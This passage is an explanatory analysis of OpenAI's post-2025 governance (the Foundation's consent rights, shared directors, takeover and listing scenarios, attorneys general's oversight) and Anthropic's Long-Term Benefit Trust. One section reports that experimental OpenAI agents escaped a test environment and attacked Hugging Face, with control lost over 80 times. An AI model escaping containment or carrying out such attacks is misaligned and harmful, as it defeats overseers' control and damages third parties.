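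Several large decisions are not among the six. OpenAI Group can borrow money, buy other companies and sell non-voting shares without the Foundation's approval. The Foundation also has no specific right to block changes to the OpenAI Charter. This published statement of principles includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise is not in the certificate. OpenAI Group has separately committed to California that it will publish the Charter.

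### Removing directors and the chief executive

According to OpenAI, the Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors at any time. Not For Private Gain reports, citing Article V of the certificate, that stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

On the October 2025 figures, the other stockholders would find it difficult to remove a director. If every share has one vote, they hold 74% of the votes and need almost 67%, so about nine-tenths of their shares would have to support the removal. They could not succeed without Microsoft. Only the Foundation can fill the empty seat, and it could choose someone with the same views. Still, the threat of removal might discourage a director from putting the mission ahead of returns.

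None of the six consent rights covers the chief executive. The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman directly in November 2023. The chief executive now works for OpenAI Group, whose board ordinarily decides on dismissal, and the Foundation has to act through the directors it appoints. The California memorandum gives the Foundation no direct power to dismiss the chief executive and sets no voting threshold for OpenAI Group's board.

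The voting threshold would affect how many directors the Foundation had to replace. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Assume that those nine, including Altman, are the whole board, and that six Foundation directors, a bare majority, want to remove him. At least four of the six would also be directors of OpenAI Group. If its board decides by simple majority, removal would take five votes, and the Foundation would have to replace at most one opponent. If removal instead required two-thirds of the eight directors who are not employees, it would take six votes, and the Foundation might have to replace two. Either way, a determined Foundation could succeed, but it would need two decisions where the nonprofit's board once needed one. The delay would give employees, investors and the chief executive more time to organize against it.

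### A takeover bid

Suppose a large technology company, here called Harrier, offers $650 billion in cash for OpenAI Group, which was valued at about $500 billion in October 2025. The Foundation would receive $39 billion more than its stake was worth at that valuation, and the other stockholders would gain $111 billion.

1. **Harrier proposes a merger.** OpenAI Group's board can turn it down. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they have no *Revlon* duty to seek the highest price.
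2. **The board likes the offer.** It still cannot sign, because a cash purchase of the whole company would almost certainly be a deemed liquidation event. The Foundation has to approve first, and must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents.
3. **The Foundation refuses.** The merger cannot lawfully go ahead, even if every other stockholder supports it.
4. **Harrier offers to buy shares directly.** OpenAI Group itself sells nothing in this case, so the veto may not apply. If all the other stockholders accept, Harrier owns 74% of the equity.
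5. **Harrier tries to take over the board.** It has more than two-thirds of the votes and can remove three of the nine directors in a year. But the Foundation appoints their replacements. Harrier would have paid $481 billion for a company that it could not direct.
6. **Harrier tries to buy the technology instead.** Buying the models and code would be a sale of material assets and need the Foundation's approval. A non-exclusive licence might not, but OpenAI Group's board would still have to agree to it.

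Harrier cannot buy the Foundation either, because a nonprofit has no shares to sell. It would have to persuade the Foundation's directors. They owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public, so they could refuse the $39 billion if the sale would harm the mission. They could also argue that the extra money would pay for charitable work that serves the mission.

The same structure offers much less protection if the bid is friendly. Suppose the nine shared directors think joining Harrier is the best way to pay for more computing power. They approve the merger as directors of OpenAI Group, then approve it again as directors of the Foundation, where they have nine of the eleven votes. The California memorandum doesn't require them to abstain, and it doesn't give the other two directors a separate vote. After that, the remaining protection lies with the attorneys general and the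 courts.

The nonprofit's veto is strong against an outsider whom OpenAI's leaders want to keep out, which may be partly why it exists. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain cites that report and argues that, if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to OpenAI Group, the rights mainly strengthen those directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft.

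### A stock market listing

OpenAI may list its shares in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). None of the six rights gives the Foundation a veto over a listing as such, so whether it can block one depends on the details of the offering.

Suppose, for simplicity, that OpenAI Group has 1,000 shares, the Foundation owns 260 of them, and OpenAI Group wants to sell 100 new ordinary shares to the public. It may already have enough authorized shares for this. Donovan reports in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* that the certificate authorizes about 17.9 billion shares of common stock and 5.5 billion of preferred, although these totals do not show how many OpenAI Group has issued. If it needs to authorize more Class B stock, the exception lets it do so without the Foundation's approval.

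The Foundation can veto the sale if the shares carry a vote on the election of directors, so OpenAI Group could avoid the veto by offering shares without that vote. The exception for shares issued in an acquisition or similar transaction would not help OpenAI Group issue Class B stock here, because it would be selling the shares to the public for cash.

The listing may still involve changes that need the Foundation's approval, because companies often adopt a new certificate and new governance guidelines before they go public. New guidelines would need the Foundation's written consent, as would a rewritten mission article or a change that damaged the Class N stock. In practice, the Foundation could delay the listing by withholding consent to any of these changes while it negotiated. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls for the Foundation to publish its written approval if a listing involves any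 of the six matters.

After the sale, the Foundation owns 260 of 1,100 shares, or about 23.6%. It still appoints every director, and the list of consent rights stays the same. The other stockholders can remove directors slightly more easily, because they now need 734 of their 840 shares, about 87%, compared with 90% before.

The Foundation may sell shares to pay for grants, which could weaken this defence further. It has committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. If it sold 160 of its 260 shares after the listing, other stockholders would hold 1,000 shares and could remove a director with about 73% of those shares. The Foundation could still name the replacement through the Class N stock.

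A listing could also create pressure to abandon the structure altogether, because investors might offer a better price if the Foundation first gave up some of its powers. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers will survive a listing.

### The Foundation can give up its Class N stock

Every consent right lasts only while the Foundation holds Class N stock. Under paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation's board decides when, "if ever", to relinquish that stock. The memorandum does not require a supermajority, a waiting period or the agreement of the directors who serve only on the Foundation's board. It also does not address whether the Foundation could transfer the stock to somebody else.

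The steward-ownership model obliges the veto holder to refuse a sale, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's directors can choose whether to refuse one, within the limits of their duties under Delaware law. Giving up control for nothing would be hard to reconcile with a duty to advance the mission. Giving it up would be easier to defend if the Foundation received billions of dollars for its programmes, or if OpenAI Group argued that it could not raise enough money otherwise.

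Some flexibility is useful, because a charity that could never give up control might have to let the company fail, and the AI industry could change so much that the Class N stock no longer served its purpose. But the memorandum gives this discretion to a board most of whose members work for both sides of the decision.

### Nine directors on two boards

At the recapitalization, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also became a director of OpenAI Group. Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says sharing directors keeps the mission and commercial success aligned and avoids "fragmented governance".

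Paragraph 14 of the memorandum required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial services company BNY, but both also joined OpenAI Group's board. In September the Foundation appointed its second Foundation-only director, Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as an observer without a vote.

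*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published a year after the agreement, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the deadline, but the agreement's wording leaves some room for doubt. In paragraph 14, OpenAI promised that "at least one current NFP director" would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano qualifies if "current" meant in office at the deadline. But he was not a director when OpenAI signed the agreement, and if the word referred to the directors of October 2025, one of them should have left OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI had itself described the step as a transition by a second Foundation director.

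Adding Christiano instead of moving an existing director slightly affects the balance of the boards. It kept the number of shared directors at nine, rather than reducing it to eight, and raised the Foundation's total to eleven. Christiano and Kolter can ask awkward questions and put objections on record, but the Foundation can't refuse anything unless four shared directors join them.

Directors who sit on both boards have two sets of duties. At the Foundation, they must serve the mission and the public. At OpenAI Group, they must usually balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests, but its certificate requires them to consider only the mission on safety and security questions. The memorandum addresses this conflict mainly through annual training on the duties of each board, provided by OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer with outside counsel.

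OpenAI Group must also have a majority of independent directors, but its board decides who counts as independent. Altman is the only director who is also in management. Critics think the board's test for independence is too narrow. Not For Private Gain note that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman and fellow director Adam D'Angelo own shares. These ties could give some directors personal or business reasons to favour OpenAI Group when its interests and the Foundation's diverge, though they don't prove that anyone would vote against the mission.

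### Is the Foundation's control illusory?

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, made the most sweeping version of this charge in court. His lawyers argued that the for-profit company effectively controls the nonprofit (KIOS, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). He asked the court to undo the restructuring and award as much as $150 billion to the nonprofit. He lost in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The case concerned breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the verdict is not evidence of how the Class N stock would work in a contested sale.

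Not For Private Gain is more moderate. It calls the final structure a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal and describes several of the Foundation's powers as meaningful. Its concern is who uses them. It says that if the shared directors turn out to be loyal mainly to OpenAI Group, the power to appoint and dismiss the Group's board would be "effectively meaningless".

OpenAI replies that the Foundation has always controlled the company and still does. It points to the Foundation's right to appoint and replace the whole board, and to the two organizations' identical missions. Before the final agreement, OpenAI had already told California's attorney general, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), that a petition from nonprofits and labour leaders contained "serious misconceptions" about its commitments.

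The Foundation's first-year record shows no clear breach of its consent rights. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that OpenAI Group had taken any of the six actions without the Foundation's approval, and no amendment to the company's certificate since the restructuring. This is modest evidence, because none of the six decisions is known to have come up. The Foundation has shown some independence on safety. Kolter testified that his committee had formally requested delays to two model releases and met no resistance. But delaying a release is a smaller test of independence than refusing a sale that would bring in billions.

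The Foundation may also lack the resources to assess a takeover bid. For a company this size, it would need lawyers, bankers and technical experts, and it should not have to rely on advisers who also work for the company being sold. As of September 2026 it had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must provide the people and services that the Foundation reasonably needs, without charge, and the Foundation's board has the final word if they disagree. That gives the Foundation access to the company's engineers, but they would be assessing a deal that could affect their own pay and jobs.

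Critics can also cite the trial testimony of Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that OpenAI Group does the research and "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research, so it would be unfair to treat this as a full account of the Foundation's role. The description is still strange, because the Foundation's most important powers have nothing to do with grants.

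The Foundation's veto could defeat a hostile bid even if every other stockholder backed it, so "illusory" goes too far. The critics have a stronger case when the shared directors favour a sale or a surrender of the Class N stock. The Foundation could still refuse, but at least four of those directors would have to vote against a plan that they or their colleagues had already supported at OpenAI Group.

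## What power do state attorneys general have over OpenAI's structure?

If the Foundation's directors favour a sale or want to give up the Class N stock, the main check on them is the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the Foundation because it is a charity. They can demand information, negotiate and go to court, but they cannot veto the Foundation's decisions. In 2025, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended nonprofit control, partly because of those powers.

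### Why a state official has a say

Stockholders can sue if a company's directors neglect their interests. A charity has no stockholders, and the people it is meant to help are often too numerous or too loosely defined to sue for themselves. Under state law, the attorney general therefore acts for them. In the extreme case of OpenAI, Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

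The Delaware attorney general's job is to see that the charity's assets serve its stated purpose. The leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which Not For Private Gain (2025) relied on in its first letter to the two attorneys general. The Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets, because a charity exists for a limited purpose. An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is beyond the charity's legal powers, even if directors with no personal stake approved it, so charity directors have far less freedom than directors of an ordinary company.

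California's authority is less obvious because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, but California's charity supervision statute covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in the state. It makes the attorney general primarily responsible for protecting those assets and ensuring that charities follow their founding documents. In its memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025), OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California". That admission would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the state has no jurisdiction.

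California courts are also strict about changing what charitable assets are used for. Not For Private Gain cites a 1977 appeal ruling that the test is whether a new use fits the original purpose, not whether the new use is desirable. Under that rule, an excellent health programme would not justify taking assets from a charity that people had funded to do something else.

An attorney general who opposed OpenAI's first plan could have asked a court for an injunction to stop it, as Pennsylvania's did in 2002 when a charitable trust tried to sell its controlling stake in Hershey Foods. Not For Private Gain also called on the two offices to seek the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and to oversee reforms themselves or appoint an independent body to do so. If the deal had already closed, an attorney general could have argued that it exceeded the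 nonprofit's powers and asked a judge to undo it, though that would have been harder once new investors had paid for their shares.

Nobody knows whether such a lawsuit would have succeeded. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital, that its competitors could offer investors and employees ordinary shares, and that its plan would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. Not For Private Gain replied that no sale price could buy back the influence the nonprofit would lose. It compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity giving up control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other good causes. It pointed out that the nonprofit would merely exchange its existing financial interest for shares, and that OpenAI had put no price on control.

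The dispute is about whether the nonprofit could serve its mission without controlling the company. The mission concerns how AGI turns out, and a fund for health care and education does little to affect that. OpenAI could answer that controlling a company without enough money to compete would not help much either. A judge would have had to weigh a prediction about the AI industry, which gave both sides a reason to settle.

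### How OpenAI's plan changed

Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to restructure. Her office hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, the investment bank whose agreement with its founder led to the Delaware litigation over contractual vetoes. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described an investigation of about a year and a half.

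On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published its plan to separate the nonprofit from the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the new company and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

Investors in OpenAI's latest funding rounds could withhold some of the money they had promised, or reclaim what they had already paid with interest, if the company failed to simplify its share structure. Engadget's *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had two years to finish the change before much of its funding could turn into debt. A lawsuit from either state could therefore have hurt OpenAI by using up that time, even if the company eventually won.

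Opponents wrote to the attorneys general because those officials could act on their complaints. A coalition that included the California Teamsters petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Meta, a competitor, told him that the conversion would "flout the law". On April 17, 2025, Not For Private Gain sent its first letter, signed by former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates such as Geoffrey Hinton and Joseph Stiglitz. The letter listed thirteen questions for OpenAI and asked the two offices to keep the nonprofit in control.

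On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business after all. A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued in a second letter that "control" might mean little. At the time, the nonprofit managed the operating company through a wholly owned intermediary, and the operating company's agreement put the mission ahead of profit. Under the new plan, the nonprofit might only be able to elect directors, who would by default have to balance the mission against stockholders' interests.

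Moving management of OpenAI's business from the nonprofit to a separate board would also weaken the attorneys general, because their authority over charities covers only a charity's own decisions. If the nonprofit managed the business and made a decision that harmed the mission, an attorney general could challenge that decision directly, but if a separate board made it, the attorney general could mainly ask why the nonprofit didn't replace the directors responsible. The two offices' negotiations over the nonprofit's control therefore also affected their own power over OpenAI.

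OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalization on October 10 and 13. The memorandum is dated October 27, and the next day Jennings issued a statement of no objection and the new structure took effect. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the two documents and compares the result with what came before:

| | Until October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
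|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | That of a minority stockholder | Appoints directors and holds consent rights |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| The nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, according to 2023 reporting, plus all profits above a cap | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares, with no right to profits above a cap | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant but no right to profits above a cap |
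| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The company, by default | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
| Attorney general oversight | All of the business, through the nonprofit | Almost none of the business | The nonprofit's use of its remaining powers, plus the 20 concessions |

OpenAI conceded a great deal compared with its first proposal, but the nonprofit still ended up with less power than it had before the restructuring. The two offices did not preserve the profit caps or the rule that reserved AGI for the nonprofit. Some of the increase in the nonprofit's shareholding, from a reported $30 billion to $130 billion, came from OpenAI's growth rather than from bargaining. Not For Private Gain estimates that the $30 billion was 9% to 19% of OpenAI's value at the time. At the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, the same percentages would have been worth roughly $45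 billion to $95 billion.

Bonta's promise not to object relied on the recapitalization being financially fair to the nonprofit, and Moelis & Company advised Jennings. But OpenAI has not fully disclosed the terms of the warrant or of the old profit caps, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether what the nonprofit received was a fair price for what it gave up.

The attorneys general say they prompted the change in OpenAI's plan, though they have an interest in taking the credit. OpenAI was also facing Musk's lawsuit and a lot of public criticism. Still, the attorneys general probably had considerable influence, since they, unlike the other critics, obtained signed commitments.

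### What the agreements let the attorneys general do

Under paragraph 19 of the California memorandum, the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation;
- an amendment to that certificate that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other Class N rights;
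- a move of either organization's headquarters out of California.

This list is shorter than the Foundation's list of six consent rights. For example, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's approval to sell material assets, but the Foundation doesn't have to notify California before approving the sale unless it amounts to a change of control. The memorandum doesn't define "change of control", so a sale of one important model or a research division might go through without formal notice.

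It is also unclear what "before consenting to" covers. If the Foundation surrendered its Class N stock, it would be giving up its own property, not consenting to something OpenAI Group had proposed. The attorney general could reasonably argue that a surrender requires notice because it changes who controls OpenAI Group. The Foundation could reply that paragraph 2 of the memorandum deals with surrender separately and leaves that decision to its board. The headquarters clause has a similar problem, because moving OpenAI Group's headquarters is not among the six decisions that need the Foundation's approval. If OpenAI Group moved without asking, the Foundation might never give the consent that triggers the notice.

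The attorney general has more control over the timetable than the 21-day period suggests. A notice must include every material fact, and an incomplete one does not count as filed. He can also request more information during his review. A disagreement over missing documents could delay the deal for weeks, though he would need a plausible reason to call the notice incomplete.

The attorney general may hire experts to review material transactions that require notice, and the Foundation must pay the reasonable cost. Without this right, the state would have to use public money to match the bankers and engineers available to OpenAI. However, the charity pays rather than the company that wants the deal, and the right does not cover routine monitoring.

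Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet with the attorney general twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must help set the agenda and provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. According to Not For Private Gain, Delaware's statement contains matching terms on notice, experts and meetings.

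The California memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI can't end it on its own after a change of leadership or a stock market listing. But a future attorney general could agree to end it, and the memorandum does not require a judge's approval or public notice first. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so if the Foundation approved a merger without giving notice, the attorney general would have to persuade the court to stop the merger or order some other remedy.

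The parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit. Several promises in it describe what OpenAI Group will do, but that company did not yet exist as a public benefit corporation when the two parties signed the memorandum. A court might still hold OpenAI Group to those promises directly, because the definition of "OpenAI" includes the nonprofit's subsidiaries. Otherwise, the attorney general would have to sue the nonprofit for failing to make OpenAI Group comply.

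The agreement adds to the offices' existing powers. Bonta expressly waived none of his rights, and his promise not to object depends on the information OpenAI gave him being complete and accurate. Not For Private Gain argues that the new arrangement could produce more oversight in practice, even though the nonprofit controls less of the business. The offices can now enforce specific promises as well as general duties, and the meetings oblige them to pay attention. The argument is sensible but assumes that OpenAI answers the offices' questions.

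### Why notice is weaker than a veto

California law gives the attorney general a stronger power over nonprofit hospitals. Under the state's Corporations Code, a nonprofit that operates a health facility must notify him and get his written consent before it sells a material part of its assets. He can refuse, or consent subject to conditions such as keeping certain services open. This is a full veto, although the nonprofit can challenge his decision in court.

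In the friendly version of the hypothetical Harrier takeover, the nine directors who sit on both OpenAI boards support the sale. If the hospital rule applied to OpenAI, the Foundation still could not complete the sale until the attorney general approved it. If he refused, the Foundation would have to sue to overturn the refusal.

Under the memorandum, the Foundation sends the attorney general a complete notice and waits 21 days before consenting to a sale. If he objects, the Foundation can still consent unless a judge stops it, which requires him to sue and show that the sale would breach the directors' duties or threaten the charity's purpose. If he does nothing, the Foundation can consent on day 22, whereas under the hospital rule his silence blocks the deal. The memorandum's clause on costs refers to the attorney general "making the determination", but no other clause gives him a determination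 to make.

Delaware's review of the recapitalization took 384 days. With a 21-day notice period, an attorney general would have three weeks to hire experts, understand the deal, decide whether to oppose it and prepare a request for an injunction.

This matters less for a merger than for a change to the mission. The Foundation has to approve a merger before OpenAI Group signs the agreement, and a merger of this size would normally take months to close after that, which the attorney general could use to prepare his case. An amendment to the mission can take effect as soon as OpenAI Group files it with Delaware. If he missed the 21 days, he would be asking a court to reverse an amendment that had already taken effect.

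A threat to sue can still produce results, as it did in 2025. That threat worked partly because investors had set deadlines, and a company with plenty of cash and no deadline might prefer to fight. It also depends on the attorney general, who has a limited budget, has to think about elections, and may not want to take on one of the state's most valuable companies.

California's interests are mixed. The memorandum's opening pages emphasize OpenAI's jobs and tax payments, and one of the four notice triggers protects the state's economy more than it protects humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A state official might therefore hesitate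 to block a deal that OpenAI says it needs, though Bonta has since sued OpenAI despite these economic ties.

### What the two offices have done since

After the restructuring, Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". In the first year, neither is known to have accused OpenAI of breaking the agreements on its structure, and none of the four events that require notice is known to have happened.

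In April 2026, shortly before the trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI asked the two attorneys general to investigate him for possible anti-competitive behaviour. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the case could undermine OpenAI's October agreements with them. Bonta's office said it was reviewing the letter. Critics have also lobbied the two offices. In May, the group behind the *OpenAI Report Card* wrote to Bonta that the overlapping boards lacked enough safeguards for independent oversight.

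Neither office appears to have taken a public position on OpenAI's plan to list its shares. A listing is not one of the four events that require notice, so OpenAI could go public without giving 21 days' notice if it did not change the mission, the Class N rights, control or the headquarters. The attorneys general could still raise the subject at their regular meetings.

Other states have been more visible. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general began investigating user safety, data practices and child protection just after OpenAI filed confidentially to go public. Ten attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings. These actions might affect the timing or price of an offering, but they don't concern the Foundation's control.

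The two offices became much more active after July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. He said in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that developers who let their models carry out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable". *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware had also served a subpoena.

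On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

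OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

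Bonta's two claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance law, not on his supervision of charities, so he could have brought them against a developer with no nonprofit parent. They may be easier to prove, since he doesn't have to show that the Foundation's directors betrayed its mission. But he is asking the court to change how OpenAI tests its models and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would leave its ownership and boards as they are.

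The fixed penalties could be small. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, perhaps by the number of people OpenAI misled, and reach a far larger sum. Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of the charitable assets that the attorney general is supposed to protect.

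The complaint also casts doubt on how much the state has learned from the regular meetings. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta's account is accurate, the company withheld information about its most serious failures after promising him timely information about its operations. He would have the same problem in a takeover, with 21 days to get the information he needed.

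## Can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust block a sale?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest thing Anthropic has to a nonprofit parent. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it cannot refuse a merger itself, but it can stop one through the board. The trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a Delaware board has to approve a merger before the stockholders vote. This only works if the trust can put enough opponents of the deal on the board in time, and if nobody takes its powers away first.

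### The trust as Anthropic designed it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the documents for Anthropic's 2021 funding round. The committee would not elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic looked for weaknesses in the legal design, chose the members, and turned the committee into a trust.

The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law and has the same purpose as the company. Its trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance stockholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Unlike the foundation in steward ownership, the trustees have no instruction to refuse every sale, so they could accept a merger they thought would serve the mission.

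The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but according to Morley and colleagues, they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They may ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. The company can refuse a request if it needs to protect customers' confidential information, or if the effort of meeting the request would clearly outweigh the benefit to the trust. In a contested sale, the trustees might have to get the facts from managers who wanted the deal.

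Two of the first trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, left within a year, and Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Zachary Robinson has since left as well. Anthropic's prominent recent appointments to the trust are Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may not hinder the trustees much in judging the terms of a bid, but they would also have to decide whether the buyer could be trusted with dangerous models.

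The trust's powers come from its Class T stock. Under the 2023 design, the trust would gain a majority of the board within four years, in steps that depended on time and how much money Anthropic raised. The company also created a separate board seat for its newer investors.

### The override in the earlier certificate

Anthropic's 2023 design let a supermajority of stockholders override the trustees, but the company did not say how large it had to be.

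Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware in 2024. He published the thresholds on ailabwatch, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. There were two routes, and both became harder a year after the trust reached its full powers:

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
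| Separate approval by three groups | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred and 75% of the other voting preferred |
| A single vote of all voting stock except Class T | 75% | 85% |

These dates depend on when the trust's powers finished phasing in. Under the certificate, that would happen on May 24, 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Stein-Perlman dated the end of the phase-in to November 2024, which implies that the board made its determination around March of that year. The higher thresholds therefore took effect in November 2025.

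Under the later rules, the first route to overriding the trust needed 75% of the founders' stock, and the second needed 85% of everyone's. If the founders held more than 15% of all the votes and stayed united, nobody could override the trust without them. The founders would also need outside investors, and Stein-Perlman could not tell how hard those investors would be to persuade because he did not know who held which shares.

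The override looked much weaker because at least 75% of the directors also had to approve any change to the trust's provisions in the certificate. On a five-member board that means four directors, so once the trust had elected three, at least two of its choices had to agree. The trust could remove directors who seemed likely to agree. This requirement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of a process that needs no consent from the trustees, and Stein-Perlman suspected that the company was describing a different document, the trust agreement.

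Anthropic had not published that agreement. According to Morley and colleagues, it follows the same amendment rules as the certificate and the other key contracts, and one of those rules lets a supermajority of stockholders make amendments without the trustees. Unless the directors must also approve, stockholders could change the trustees' instructions without changing the Class T stock. Stein-Perlman also worried that the company and some long-standing stockholders could easily subvert the trust because they can enforce the agreement. Delaware's purpose trust law allows such enforcement, however, and the right to enforce a trust's rules does not include a right to rewrite them.

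A later reading of the certificate makes the unpublished trust agreement look even more important. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, examined the version that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and found no stockholder override. That version allows the Class T stock to be converted into ordinary common stock only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement. Stein-Perlman had noticed a similar protection in the earlier version, a clause that seemed to stop Anthropic from disempowering the trust as long as the Class T stock existed, but he said he could not reconcile it with the amendment rules.

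### Five classes of stock and seven founders

Anthropic replaced much of this arrangement for its stock market listing. In September 2026 it asked its shareholders to give the co-founders voting control over most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Its leaders had never had extra votes before. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October describes five classes of common stock:

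| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only to elect and remove Class T directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
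| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Each of the seven founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of them can normally direct the Class F share (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*). Some decisions need more than a simple majority. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A vote, provided that enough Class A holders took part (Libnanews' *Anthropic*).

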